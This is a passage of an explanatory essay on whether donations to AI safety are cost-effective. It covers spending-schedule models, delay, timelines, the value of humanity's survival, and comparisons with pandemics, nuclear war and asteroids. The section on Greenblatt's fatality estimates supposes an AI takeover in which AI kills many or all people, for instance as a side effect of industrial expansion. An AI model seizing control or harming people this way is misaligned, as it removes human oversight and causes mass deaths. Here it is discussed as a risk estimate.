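| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. For the $4 billion fund they assumed, 3% is $120 million and 35% is $1.4 billion. The highest and lowest rates both occur in the hard case, because the best rate there depends on when AI arrives. If AI is likely soon, the funder has to spend the money while it can still help. If AI is decades away, saving may be the only way to afford enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve.

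Changing the spending schedule matters most when AI is near. Compared with spending 4% every year, the best schedule multiplies the chance of success by 1.39 in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by only 1.02 in the hard case with a 2050 median. For the medium case with a 2040 median, Cook and Corlouer reported a gain of 15% in one place and about 30% in another.

In their results, increasing the fund from $4 billion to $4.4 billion raises the discounted chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%, which implies a price of about $2.7 million per basis point. That is a tenth of Sempere's median for technical research, partly because the estimate is for a funder who follows the best possible schedule. As the fund grows from $6 billion to $40 billion, the average price is about $12 million per basis point.

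Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary instead of using one guess for each. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These results still favoured faster spending, but at rates well below the 35% at the top of the original range.

### Money spent after an alarm

The model can include a "fire alarm", a warning so clear that the funder knows when human-level AI will arrive and can spend heavily until then. Cook guessed that it would last half a year and that the funder would manage to spend 10% of the remaining money in that time. The rates in the table assume no alarm. Adding the half-year alarm raises the chance of success by 36% in relative terms, and adding a year-long alarm in which the funder spends 20% of the money raises it by 56%.

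A fast takeoff would probably shorten this phase. For research after an alarm, Cook lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05, because he expected panic, secrecy and a shortage of people with access to the newest systems. If the phase lasts *T* years, then

research produced ∝ *T* × (money spent / *T*)^0.05

Cutting the phase from six months to one month reduces the research by 82%, even if the funder spends the same amount. Spending ten times as much increases the research by only 12%. If these guesses are right, a donor who expects a fast takeoff can't save enough to make up for the lost time.

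The economist Phil Trammell found a mistake in this part of the model, which is that the results depend on the unit of money. Suppose the funder spends $800 million a year. If we measure money in millions, lowering the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts research output by 81%. If we measure it in billions, the same change raises output by 6%. Cook acknowledged the problem and said he hadn't recalculated the results. The main table leaves out the alarm, so this particular mistake doesn't affect it.

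Trammell thought the general approach was sound for a funder who controls the whole budget, but that the model's mistakes made its numbers unreliable. A funder who controls only part of the money also has to consider how other funders will respond. If they will spend quickly anyway, it may do better to save, even when the field as a whole is spending too slowly.

Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest omission from their model was research by people outside the funder's control, which matters most if AI is far away. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The starting fund was a share of $32.3 billion in wealth linked to effective altruism. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. Cook and Corlouer found that a much smaller fund should save more at first, so the loss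 weakened the case for their higher spending rates.

### What leftover money is worth

Michael Dickens also found that donors should spend faster if AI is likely to arrive sooner, but his simpler model gives much lower spending rates. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much is enough, and invest the rest. If they have funded enough research by the time AI arrives, humanity survives and they can use the remaining money for other good purposes. Otherwise everyone dies and the money is worth nothing.

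| Median arrival of human-level AI | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| 2050 | Peak of 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In Dickens's model, the giving rate stays at or below about 5% because donors value the money left over. An earlier version of the model gave that money no value, and under some conditions the best plan was to spend everything at once. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't value leftover money either. Cook has since written that capital will most likely be useless after human-level AI arrives, which supports faster giving. If he's right, Dickens's rates are too low even if the rest of Dickens's model is correct.

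Dickens also assumed that donors could instantly turn any amount of money into research. His model therefore has no penalty for rushing to spend money later, while Cook and Corlouer's has a large one. This makes saving look better than it would if charities needed years to hire and train people. Even so, he thought it more likely than not that donors were spending too slowly on the long-term future.

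### Buying a delay

In both models, donors can't change when AI arrives, but a gift might help to delay it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared the safety work people could do during a delay with the other dangers they would face in the meantime.

He distinguished risks that build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, from those that come from a single step, such as building superintelligence. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower this chance by one percentage point. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, he put the risk that builds up at about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay would reduce AI risk by roughly 300 times as much as it increased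 the other risks.

The risks from other new technologies weaken this result. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers add up to about 8% over the century, or eight basis points a year if the risk is spread evenly. A delay still lowers total risk on those numbers. It would raise the total if the danger from other technologies were concentrated in the next few years, or if safety research had slowed so much that another year achieved very little. McAleese also worried that cheaper computers would let more groups build superintelligence after a long delay.

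If his estimate of 100 basis points a year is right, a one-month delay removes about eight basis points of risk. At Sempere's median price, removing that much risk through technical research would cost about $225 million. But the estimate is a guess with little evidence behind it, and it might not hold for a delay in which companies simply wait.

In a working paper, Bostrom (2026) considered only the interests of people now alive and often reached a different conclusion. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population. If safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would lose as many lives as adding 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk, which cancels most of the benefit that McAleese expected. For many of the inputs he tried, Bostrom preferred to reach human-level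 AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A gift that slows the takeoff could fit that plan even if one that delays human-level AI would not.

### Whether short timelines deserve priority

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the common argument that donors should concentrate on short timelines because the risk is higher and fewer people will have time to work on it. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very powerful AI, considered three dates by which AI might do all AI research itself. It compared how much good people could do in each case, leaving aside how likely each one was.

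If advanced AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably build it first, governments will have prepared little, and the takeoff will probably be fast. If it arrives in 2035, China might lead, and institutions will have had years to get used to AI. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and a slower takeoff might let people use a lot of AI labour for safety work. Forethought expects a later arrival to go with a slower takeoff, because if each improvement is harder to find, AI takes longer to arrive and then improves more slowly.

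Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future would go well without one. Two Forethought researchers estimated the value of a future without a takeover on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

| Date of full automation | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The 2027 figures were lower mainly because a few people might seize control, and the 2045 figures were lower because authoritarian governments would have more influence. The first researcher's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but 2035 still comes out best. Someone trying to prevent a takeover would do better to focus on 2027 than on 2035 only if they could reduce the risk in 2027 by at least 29% more on the first estimate, or 54% more on the second. They would also have to allow for how likely each date is.

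Forethought concluded that work against AI takeover probably does the most good if full automation is two to ten years away. Researchers and policy experts who can start immediately should give more weight to the shorter timelines in that range. Funders should give more weight to the longer ones, because organisations can't hire and train enough people to use tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Work to improve the future in other ways probably does the most good if automation is more than ten years away.

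The estimates of value are weak evidence for this. Both researchers said many of their numbers were guesses, and Forethought said that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have put 2027 first. The practical argument about funders is stronger. A gift made in December 2026 has about a year to help in the 2027 scenario, which is too little time for most recruitment and training. But someone giving $1,000 doesn't have to find ways to spend billions, and could still help if an organisation has a qualified person ready to start.

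### When AI can do the research

The case for saving is strongest if donors will soon be able to buy safety research from AI. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggested in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that investments could grow 10 to 100 times in value. Donors could then pay for AI systems to do the research, without having to find and train people. They argued for spending most philanthropic money during the takeoff, but thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors.

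*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply in Manifund's newsletter (August 2026), recommends that large donors give 30% to 50% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, rather than the roughly 5% it attributes to MacAskill's draft. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money would grow along with that of a donor who waits. In the reply's example, $1 billion given today is half of the year's funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, the donor has $10 billion but total giving is $1 trillion a year, so the donor's share is only 1%. If returns to funding are logarithmic, the later gift would remove far less risk.

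That comparison might be too pessimistic about waiting, because AI researchers could be so cheap and plentiful that returns diminish more slowly than they do now. But donors would need enough time to use these AI researchers. Ajeya Cotra said in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025 that there might be only 12 months between automated AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence. The leading company might refuse to sell its best systems, or charge too much because it wanted the computing power for itself. Cotra suggested that a foundation could own shares in chip makers to hedge against high prices, but that wouldn't help if the company refused to sell.

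Some preparations also take years no matter what AI can do. Cotra's examples were stockpiles of protective equipment and public support for a treaty between the United States and China. *We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar point about training researchers and earning policymakers' trust, and concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. Money given now can pay for these preparations, while saved money might pay for AI labour later, so a large foundation has reason to give some now and save some.

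Cook and Corlouer suggested treating a slow takeoff with useful AI tools as an alarm phase, when spending has high returns. Even this doesn't clearly favour saving. In their main model, adding an alarm raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, though Cook expected the opposite in his later simulations. Neither the model nor the simulations included AI that could replace most researchers.

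Forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than these models assumed. Cook and Corlouer's middle case had a 2040 median for human-level AI. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding is mid-2028, and Lifland's is 2032. Automated coding comes before human-level AI in everything else, so the dates aren't interchangeable. Still, the 2030 column, with rates of 25% to 35%, fits these forecasts better than the 2050 column. Dickens's rate would rise only from about 3% to 5%. In Cotton-Barratt's formulas, if nothing else changes, raising the ratio of probabilities from 0.22 to 1 makes work on early arrival 15 times as valuable in the first model and three times as valuable in the second.

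Changing a spending schedule helps much less after a small change in AI timelines than after a large one. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who went from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one could raise the chance of success by about 40% in relative terms by changing the schedule. For a funder whose belief in the earlier forecast rose from 40% to 60%, changing the schedule made hardly any difference.

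AI safety funders expect to spend $1.85 billion in 2026, which is more than 35% of Cook and Corlouer's original $4 billion. But the money available has also grown. If 15%, the share Cook assumed in 2022, of Ransohoff's estimated $370 billion in new charitable assets were for AI safety, the 2026 spending would be about 3% of the AI safety portion.

A small donor can't do much to change that rate but has to consider how it will affect prices. Suppose annual spending reaches $10 billion in 2030. With logarithmic returns, the price per basis point would be 5.4 times as high as in 2026, and $1,000 invested in 2026 would have to grow by about 52% a year to buy the same reduction in risk in 2030. At 7% a year, it would buy about a quarter as much.

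## What survival is worth

The last factor in the product, *V*, is what people gain if humanity avoids a catastrophe. If only people alive now count, the break-even price with malaria medicine is $3.2 billion per basis point. Counting people not yet born multiplies that price by perhaps ten or perhaps ten million, depending mostly on how long humanity would last after surviving AI.

### People now alive

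US agencies value an American life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the economy produces per person in a year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones used this figure to estimate what the United States should spend on AI risk if future generations count for nothing. Jones took Covid-19 as a benchmark. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

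His main case starts with a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each full year's worth of GDP halves whatever removable risk is left. If *G* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, then

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^*G*

Jones calculated that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gave answers from 5.9% to 29.5%, with the highest coming from adding one future generation. In 10 million simulations with random inputs, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In an article by Stanford GSB (2026), he put the right amount at 1% of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

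These shares look too high for the model's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count the cost of only one year of spending instead of ten. With all ten years included, the first dollar in the main case returns about 42 cents, so the best plan is to spend nothing. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best plan is to spend about 8% of GDP a year. Jones's conclusion holds for someone who accepts the researchers' estimates, but not at the 1% risk he presented as cautious.

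Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much of its consumption humanity should give up, every year from now on, to make powerful AI safe. In their central example, safe AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and a planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This would cut consumption to an eighth, but at 30% growth it would return to its initial level in about seven years. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10%.

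The planner counts future generations, but gives welfare a century from now only about 5% of the weight of welfare today. The results also depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the planner would accept at most a 45% chance of extinction in return for the faster growth. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, as most studies of individual behaviour suggest, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance.

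### From a nation's budget to a donor's dollar

Knowing the best level of national spending wouldn't tell a donor what $1,000 achieves. Jones assumed, without evidence from any actual programme, that spending a year's GDP removes half the removable risk. With GDP at $31 trillion and a 5% risk, his assumption implies an average price of about $250 billion per basis point of risk removed. The US government might reasonably pay that, since removing one basis point would save an expected 34,000 American lives, worth $340 billion at its usual $10 million each. A donor who can save a life abroad for $4,000 shouldn't pay more than $3.2 billion, even counting all 800,000 lives it would save worldwide.

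A commenter raised this difference under Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post about the paper ("3 OOMs" means a factor of 1,000). The poster agreed, and thought Jones had chosen the $10 million figure because policymakers already use it. His model can help persuade a government that the problem deserves a large budget, but it gives a donor no reason to think that a particular charity can reduce the risk.

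Laura Duffy's 2023 report for the research group Rethink Priorities is closer to the donor's question. She counted people who live during the next 120 to 180 years and compared malaria nets with twelve hypothetical projects, each costing $100 million. The projects differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, and how much risk they remove if they succeed. One project has a 90% chance of having an effect, and any effect has a 90% chance of being good. On average, this project would remove 1.6 basis points of risk per $1 billion and save 188 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 19 for malaria nets.

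Duffy concluded that a project has to remove more than 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion to do ten times as much good as malaria nets, which means paying less than about $670 million per basis point. Sempere's median estimate for technical safety research is $27 million per basis point, well below that limit. But his estimate implies that $1 billion removes 37 basis points, five times the highest figure that Duffy didn't label implausible, so a donor who trusts Duffy's judgement should doubt Sempere's estimate.

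The result also depends on whether animals count. Using Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer, Duffy found that campaigns against cages do as much good per $1,000 as saving 1,132 years of healthy human life, compared with 844 years for the best of her plausible existential-risk projects.

### How many people a takeover would kill

These calculations assume that the catastrophe kills everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill about half of all people. He gave a 15% chance that AI would kill everyone as a side effect of expanding its industry, for instance by boiling the oceans. He added about 5% for extinction during the takeover itself and 4% for an AI that wants people dead or changed beyond recognition, for a total of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expected about a third of people to die, so the average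 is roughly half.

Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources, probably less than a billionth of what it could eventually use. A commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a galaxy, and that an AI that cared slightly about people wouldn't necessarily set aside a small share for them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that cares enough to give up the resources actually needed, and he thought that much kindness was fairly likely. Nobody can test whether an AI would care that much, but the answer matters little to a donor who counts future generations, because survivors who had permanently lost control would probably have a much poorer future.

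### Lives lost by waiting

People now alive also lose something if safe superintelligence arrives late. Bostrom assumed that the average person has 40 years left without it. If it cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it now then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

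Someone who cares only about expected years of life should therefore accept any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure assumes that a person values the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. If they instead discount later years by 3% a year and face a constant death rate, the rest of their life is worth 1/(death rate + 0.03) years, or 18 years without superintelligence and 33 with it. The acceptable risk then falls to about 44%. Many people would set it lower still, since few would accept even odds of doubling their remaining years or dying today.

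In Bostrom's other models, people can delay AI while researchers make it safer. The best delay is short if safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worthwhile. Bostrom warned that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, and said his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

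For donors, the argument mainly concerns gifts that slow AI down. If safe superintelligence would prevent all deaths, each year of delay would lose as many lives as adding 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. Safety research that causes no delay avoids this loss. If people came to live much longer, averting extinction would save 35 times as many years of life, but a child saved from malaria might live that long too, so the comparison between preventing extinction and preventing malaria barely changes.

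### Future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and their descendants could live for as long as the Earth stays habitable.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, quantified this argument before criticising it. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, they will live 10¹⁹ years in total. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion therefore adds at least 9,000 expected years of life. In his example, the same donation spent on malaria nets has a 90% chance of saving ten children who each live another 70 years, which adds 630 expected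 years.

If the 8 billion people now alive live another 40 years on average, they have about 320 billion years left between them, so counting everyone in Pettigrew's example multiplies *V* by about 30 million. Estimates that include digital minds or other star systems are much higher. In 2013 Bostrom considered a future with 10⁵² lives and gave that number only a 1% chance of being right. Even so, he wrote, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Vasco Grilo checked the calculation in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* and found that the multiple should have been 10²¹. Bostrom's figure was too low by a factor of ten billion, but it was already so large that the correction doesn't change his conclusion.

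The long-future argument assumes that it is a loss if a happy person never exists. Some philosophers reject this because they think nobody is worse off for never having been born, and that we have reason to make people happy but not to create more people because they would be happy. A donor who agrees with them can still care about extinction for the sake of people alive now, but can't multiply the stakes by 30 million. The argument also assumes that humanity would last a very long time if it survived this century.

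### How long humanity would last

The philosopher David Thorstad challenged the second assumption in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and every century that humanity survives has the same value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected number of centuries is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

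If *r* is 20%, humanity can expect four centuries. If it is 0.1%, humanity can expect 999.

Suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and doesn't change later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth this century plus the (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries that follow on average, or 1/*r* centuries in total. The project's value is *f* × *r* × 1/*r*, or *f* centuries. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%.

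Reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth less when the risk is high. It adds 0.0005 expected centuries if the risk is 20% and 0.005 if the risk is 2%, because under these assumptions a higher risk implies a shorter expected future. This weakens the claim, often made by people who think extinction is likely, that preventing it has astronomical value.

In one of Thorstad's variations, the value of a century grows with the square of time. Cutting this century's existential risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 times if it is 0.2%. In another, every century has the same value and the project cuts the risk by a tenth in all of them, which is worth about 0.56 of a century at a 20% risk.

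The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which its technology has become dangerous before people have learned to manage it. If the danger later falls to a very low level, surviving the next century or two could secure a very long future. The table converts Thorstad's results into the value of one basis point this century. It assumes that the population stays at 8 billion and that malaria medicine has no effect on later generations. The break-even prices are rough because they ignore the extra years a young child has ahead.

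| Risk of extinction per century | Value compared with counting only people now alive | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 12.5 times | $40 billion |
| 20% for two centuries, then 1% | 200 times | $640 billion |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 350 times | $1.1 trillion |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 2,000 times | $6.4 trillion |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 20,000 times | $64 trillion |

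The time of perils has to be short as well as temporary. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has good reason to do whatever they can to survive. If the danger lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day.

Thorstad was unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting the danger to fall. Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither explained in much detail how this would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad answered that most of the risk comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave one another to pay for global safety.

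He set aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, which is the most important one for a donor to AI safety. A safe superintelligence might prevent engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If it didn't, surviving AI would leave humanity exposed to everything else. Ord's estimates of existential risk from human-made dangers other than AI add up to about 9% this century. If the risk stayed at that level every century, humanity could expect to survive about ten more centuries. If superintelligence reduced it to 0.1% per century, humanity could expect to survive 999 more.

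### Mixing the scenarios

Nobody knows which of these futures is right, so a donor has to average over them. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* considers 20 combinations of changing risk and growing value. The value of reducing the risk is finite in all of them, even over an unlimited future. This matters for the average because an infinite value in any scenario would outweigh all the others, however unlikely that scenario was.

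An unlikely scenario can dominate the average even if its value is finite. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that the risk stays at 20% forever, and gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%. The average multiplier is 0.99 × 12.5 + 0.01 × 2,000, or about 32, and 20 of that comes from the unlikely scenario. Thorstad's objection therefore lowers the stakes much less for a donor who gives even a small probability to a short time of perils.

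Rethink Priorities also found that the value of reducing risk depends on how long the reduction lasts. The value was very large only if the reduction lasted a long time, which may be implausible. Rethink Priorities suggested that humanity might face several separate periods of high risk, which it called great filters. Surviving AI would then get humanity through only one of them.

Grilo's own objection is that preventing near-term extinction may do little to make an enormous future more likely. If a project prevents extinction in 2049, the last person might die in 2050 instead. He expects most of the probability taken from the worst futures to go to slightly better ones, and almost none to futures with 10⁵² lives, just as a pen missing from a desk is far more likely to be nearby than on Mars.

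The pen is a good comparison for a measure that only postpones a catastrophe, such as a temporary ban that later collapses, but it works less well for a danger that comes once. A child who survives malaria can expect to live about as long as other children. Similarly, if building superintelligence is a single dangerous step, people who get through it safely would have whatever future normally follows. That future might be short, as Thorstad argues, but it needn't be only slightly better than extinction.

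### Donors who dislike risk

So far, we have weighted enormous benefits by their probability, even when that probability is small. Many people don't choose that way. Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but he thinks it is perfectly rational to choose the first.

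He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = worse outcome + *R*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *R* measures the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) is *p*^1.5, then *R*(0.5) is 0.35 and Sheila values the uncertain reserve at only 35 species.

Pettigrew then applies this to the future, assigning a one-in-a-million chance to a long happy future and a one-in-a-billion chance to a long miserable one that is as bad as the happy one is good. A donation that helps humanity survive makes both more likely, but raises the chance of the happy future three times as much as that of the miserable one. An ordinary expected-value calculation favours the donation, but with an exponent of 1.5 the theory favours a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity.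 Pettigrew thinks many readers will take this as proof that the method has gone wrong somewhere, and he looks for ways to resist the conclusion.

Pettigrew's conclusion depends heavily on how unlikely he makes the long happy future. With an exponent of 1.5, the weight given to a small increase in that future's probability is proportional to the square root of the probability it already has. If that probability is one in a million, the square root is a thousandth, which is too small for the threefold advantage to make up for. If the long happy future already has more than about an 11% chance, the same risk-averse donor should support survival. Many people who give to AI safety think a good future is at least that likely, so they could accept Pettigrew's theory and still donate.

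Donors can also be risk-averse about their own impact, wanting to be confident that their money helps whatever happens to the world. Duffy tested this attitude on her twelve projects. Seven of them each had a 45% chance of raising existential risk if it had any effect at all. Even a slight aversion to doing harm or achieving nothing made all seven worse than keeping the money, while malaria nets kept nearly all their value.

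## AI compared with other existential risks

A donor who wants to reduce existential risk might do more good by funding work on pandemics or nuclear war than on AI. This depends on how much risk each dollar removes, not just on how large each risk is. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk, and $100 million of research removes a thousandth of it, or one basis point. Suppose also that engineered pandemics carry a 3% risk, and $100 million of work on them removes a hundredth of it, or three basis points. Removing one basis point would then cost $100 million for AI and about $33 million for pandemics.

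The size of a risk limits how much a donor should spend on it. If asteroids have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity this century, that risk is a hundredth of a basis point. For a donor who counts only people now alive, reducing existential risk breaks even with malaria medicine at a cost of $3.2 billion per basis point, so eliminating the asteroid risk would be worth $32 million.

### Estimates of each risk

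Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known set of estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at about one in ten from AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. These were his rough personal judgements, and he thought some could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the tournament recruited 89 superforecasters, who had strong records on short-term questions about world events, and 80 experts, many of whom studied one of the risks. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with their own group, and then joined mixed teams in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade one another. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be scored for decades, the organisers also rewarded participants for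 predicting what others would say.

The table gives Ord's figures and the tournament's median answers. The domain experts are the participants who specialised in the risk in question.

| Risk | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Domain experts, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
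| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters | 0.01% | about 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 6% |

Ord counted permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction, while the tournament counted only outcomes with fewer than 5,000 survivors. Even so, AI ranks first in every column, though its margin over the other risks varies widely. Ord and the domain experts considered AI three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause such a catastrophe, while the superforecasters considered it 38 times as likely. Compared with nuclear war, AI is 100 times as likely to do so according to Ord, but only about five times as likely according to both the domain experts and the superforecasters.

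Months of discussion hardly changed either group's views on AI. The experts may have chosen their subject because they already thought it dangerous, and the superforecasters may have relied too much on a history in which no technology had destroyed humanity.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the forecasts whose outcomes were known by then. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to suspect that their 0.38% estimate is too low. But people who forecast the short-term questions more accurately did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so a donor can't use the check to decide which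 group to believe.

The institute asked about nuclear war in a separate 2024 study. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Experts thought a package of six policies would roughly halve the risk. That estimate is more useful to a donor than another probability of war, though it doesn't include the cost of persuading governments to adopt the policies.

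### Asteroids, pandemics and food

Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) is an early attempt to value protection against a specific risk. He considered a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids. He assumed that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction in the next century is one in a million and that the system would halve it. If humanity would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years, with 10 billion people alive at any one time, the system would save 8 billion expected life-years at $2.50 each.

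Matheny's system reduces extinction risk by 0.005 basis points, so a reduction of one basis point would cost $4 trillion at the same rate, which is 1,250 times the break-even price for a donor who counts only people now alive. His $2.50 figure looks cheap because almost all the years he counted belong to people not yet born. Counting those years would make work on AI look far cheaper still.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used a similar method in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They assumed that spending $250 billion on public health and biosecurity would remove 1% of the extinction risk from disease this century. They estimated that risk with several models. One used a survey from an Oxford conference, in which the median estimate of the extinction risk from engineered pandemics was 2%. Another multiplied the chance of a laboratory accident starting a pandemic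 by a one-in-10,000 chance that such a pandemic would kill everyone. If 10¹⁶ future years of life are at stake, saving one year of life would cost about $0.13 in the survey model and $31 to $1,600 in the laboratory model.

| Study | Risk removed | Cost | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, asteroids | 0.005 basis points | $20 billion | $4 trillion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey | 2 basis points | $250 billion | $125 billion |
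| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory accidents | 0.00016 to 0.008 basis points | $250 billion | $31 trillion to $1.6 quadrillion |

The gap between $125 billion and Nuño Sempere's median of $27 million for AI safety research doesn't mean that AI work is thousands of times better, because the two estimates were made differently. Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose a high cost and a small effect to show that biosecurity spending was worthwhile even on pessimistic assumptions, while Sempere gave his best guess. The $250 billion would also prevent ordinary epidemics, a benefit the price per basis point leaves out. Millett and Snyder-Beattie both worked in biosecurity and were arguing for more money for their own field, but their assumptions make it look worse than it probably is.

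In a 2022 paper, David Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI with their own cause, resilient foods, which people could produce with little or no sunlight. Smoke from a large nuclear war, or ash and gas from a volcano, could block the sun and ruin harvests for years. People might survive on mushrooms, seaweed and sugar made from wood if somebody had already worked out how to produce enough. The paper uses simulations to estimate how likely such a disaster is, how often it would permanently damage civilisation, and how much preparation would help.

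The model, whose inputs come partly from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes, gives 99% confidence that a dollar for resilient foods does more good than a dollar for AI safety. This falls to 86% after the first $100 million. A second version, with inputs from one of the authors, gives 99% at first and 95% after the $100 million. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, the charity that does this work, so a donor should treat the result as a case made by its supporters. According to the paper, the models may also leave out so much that real confidence should be considerably lower.

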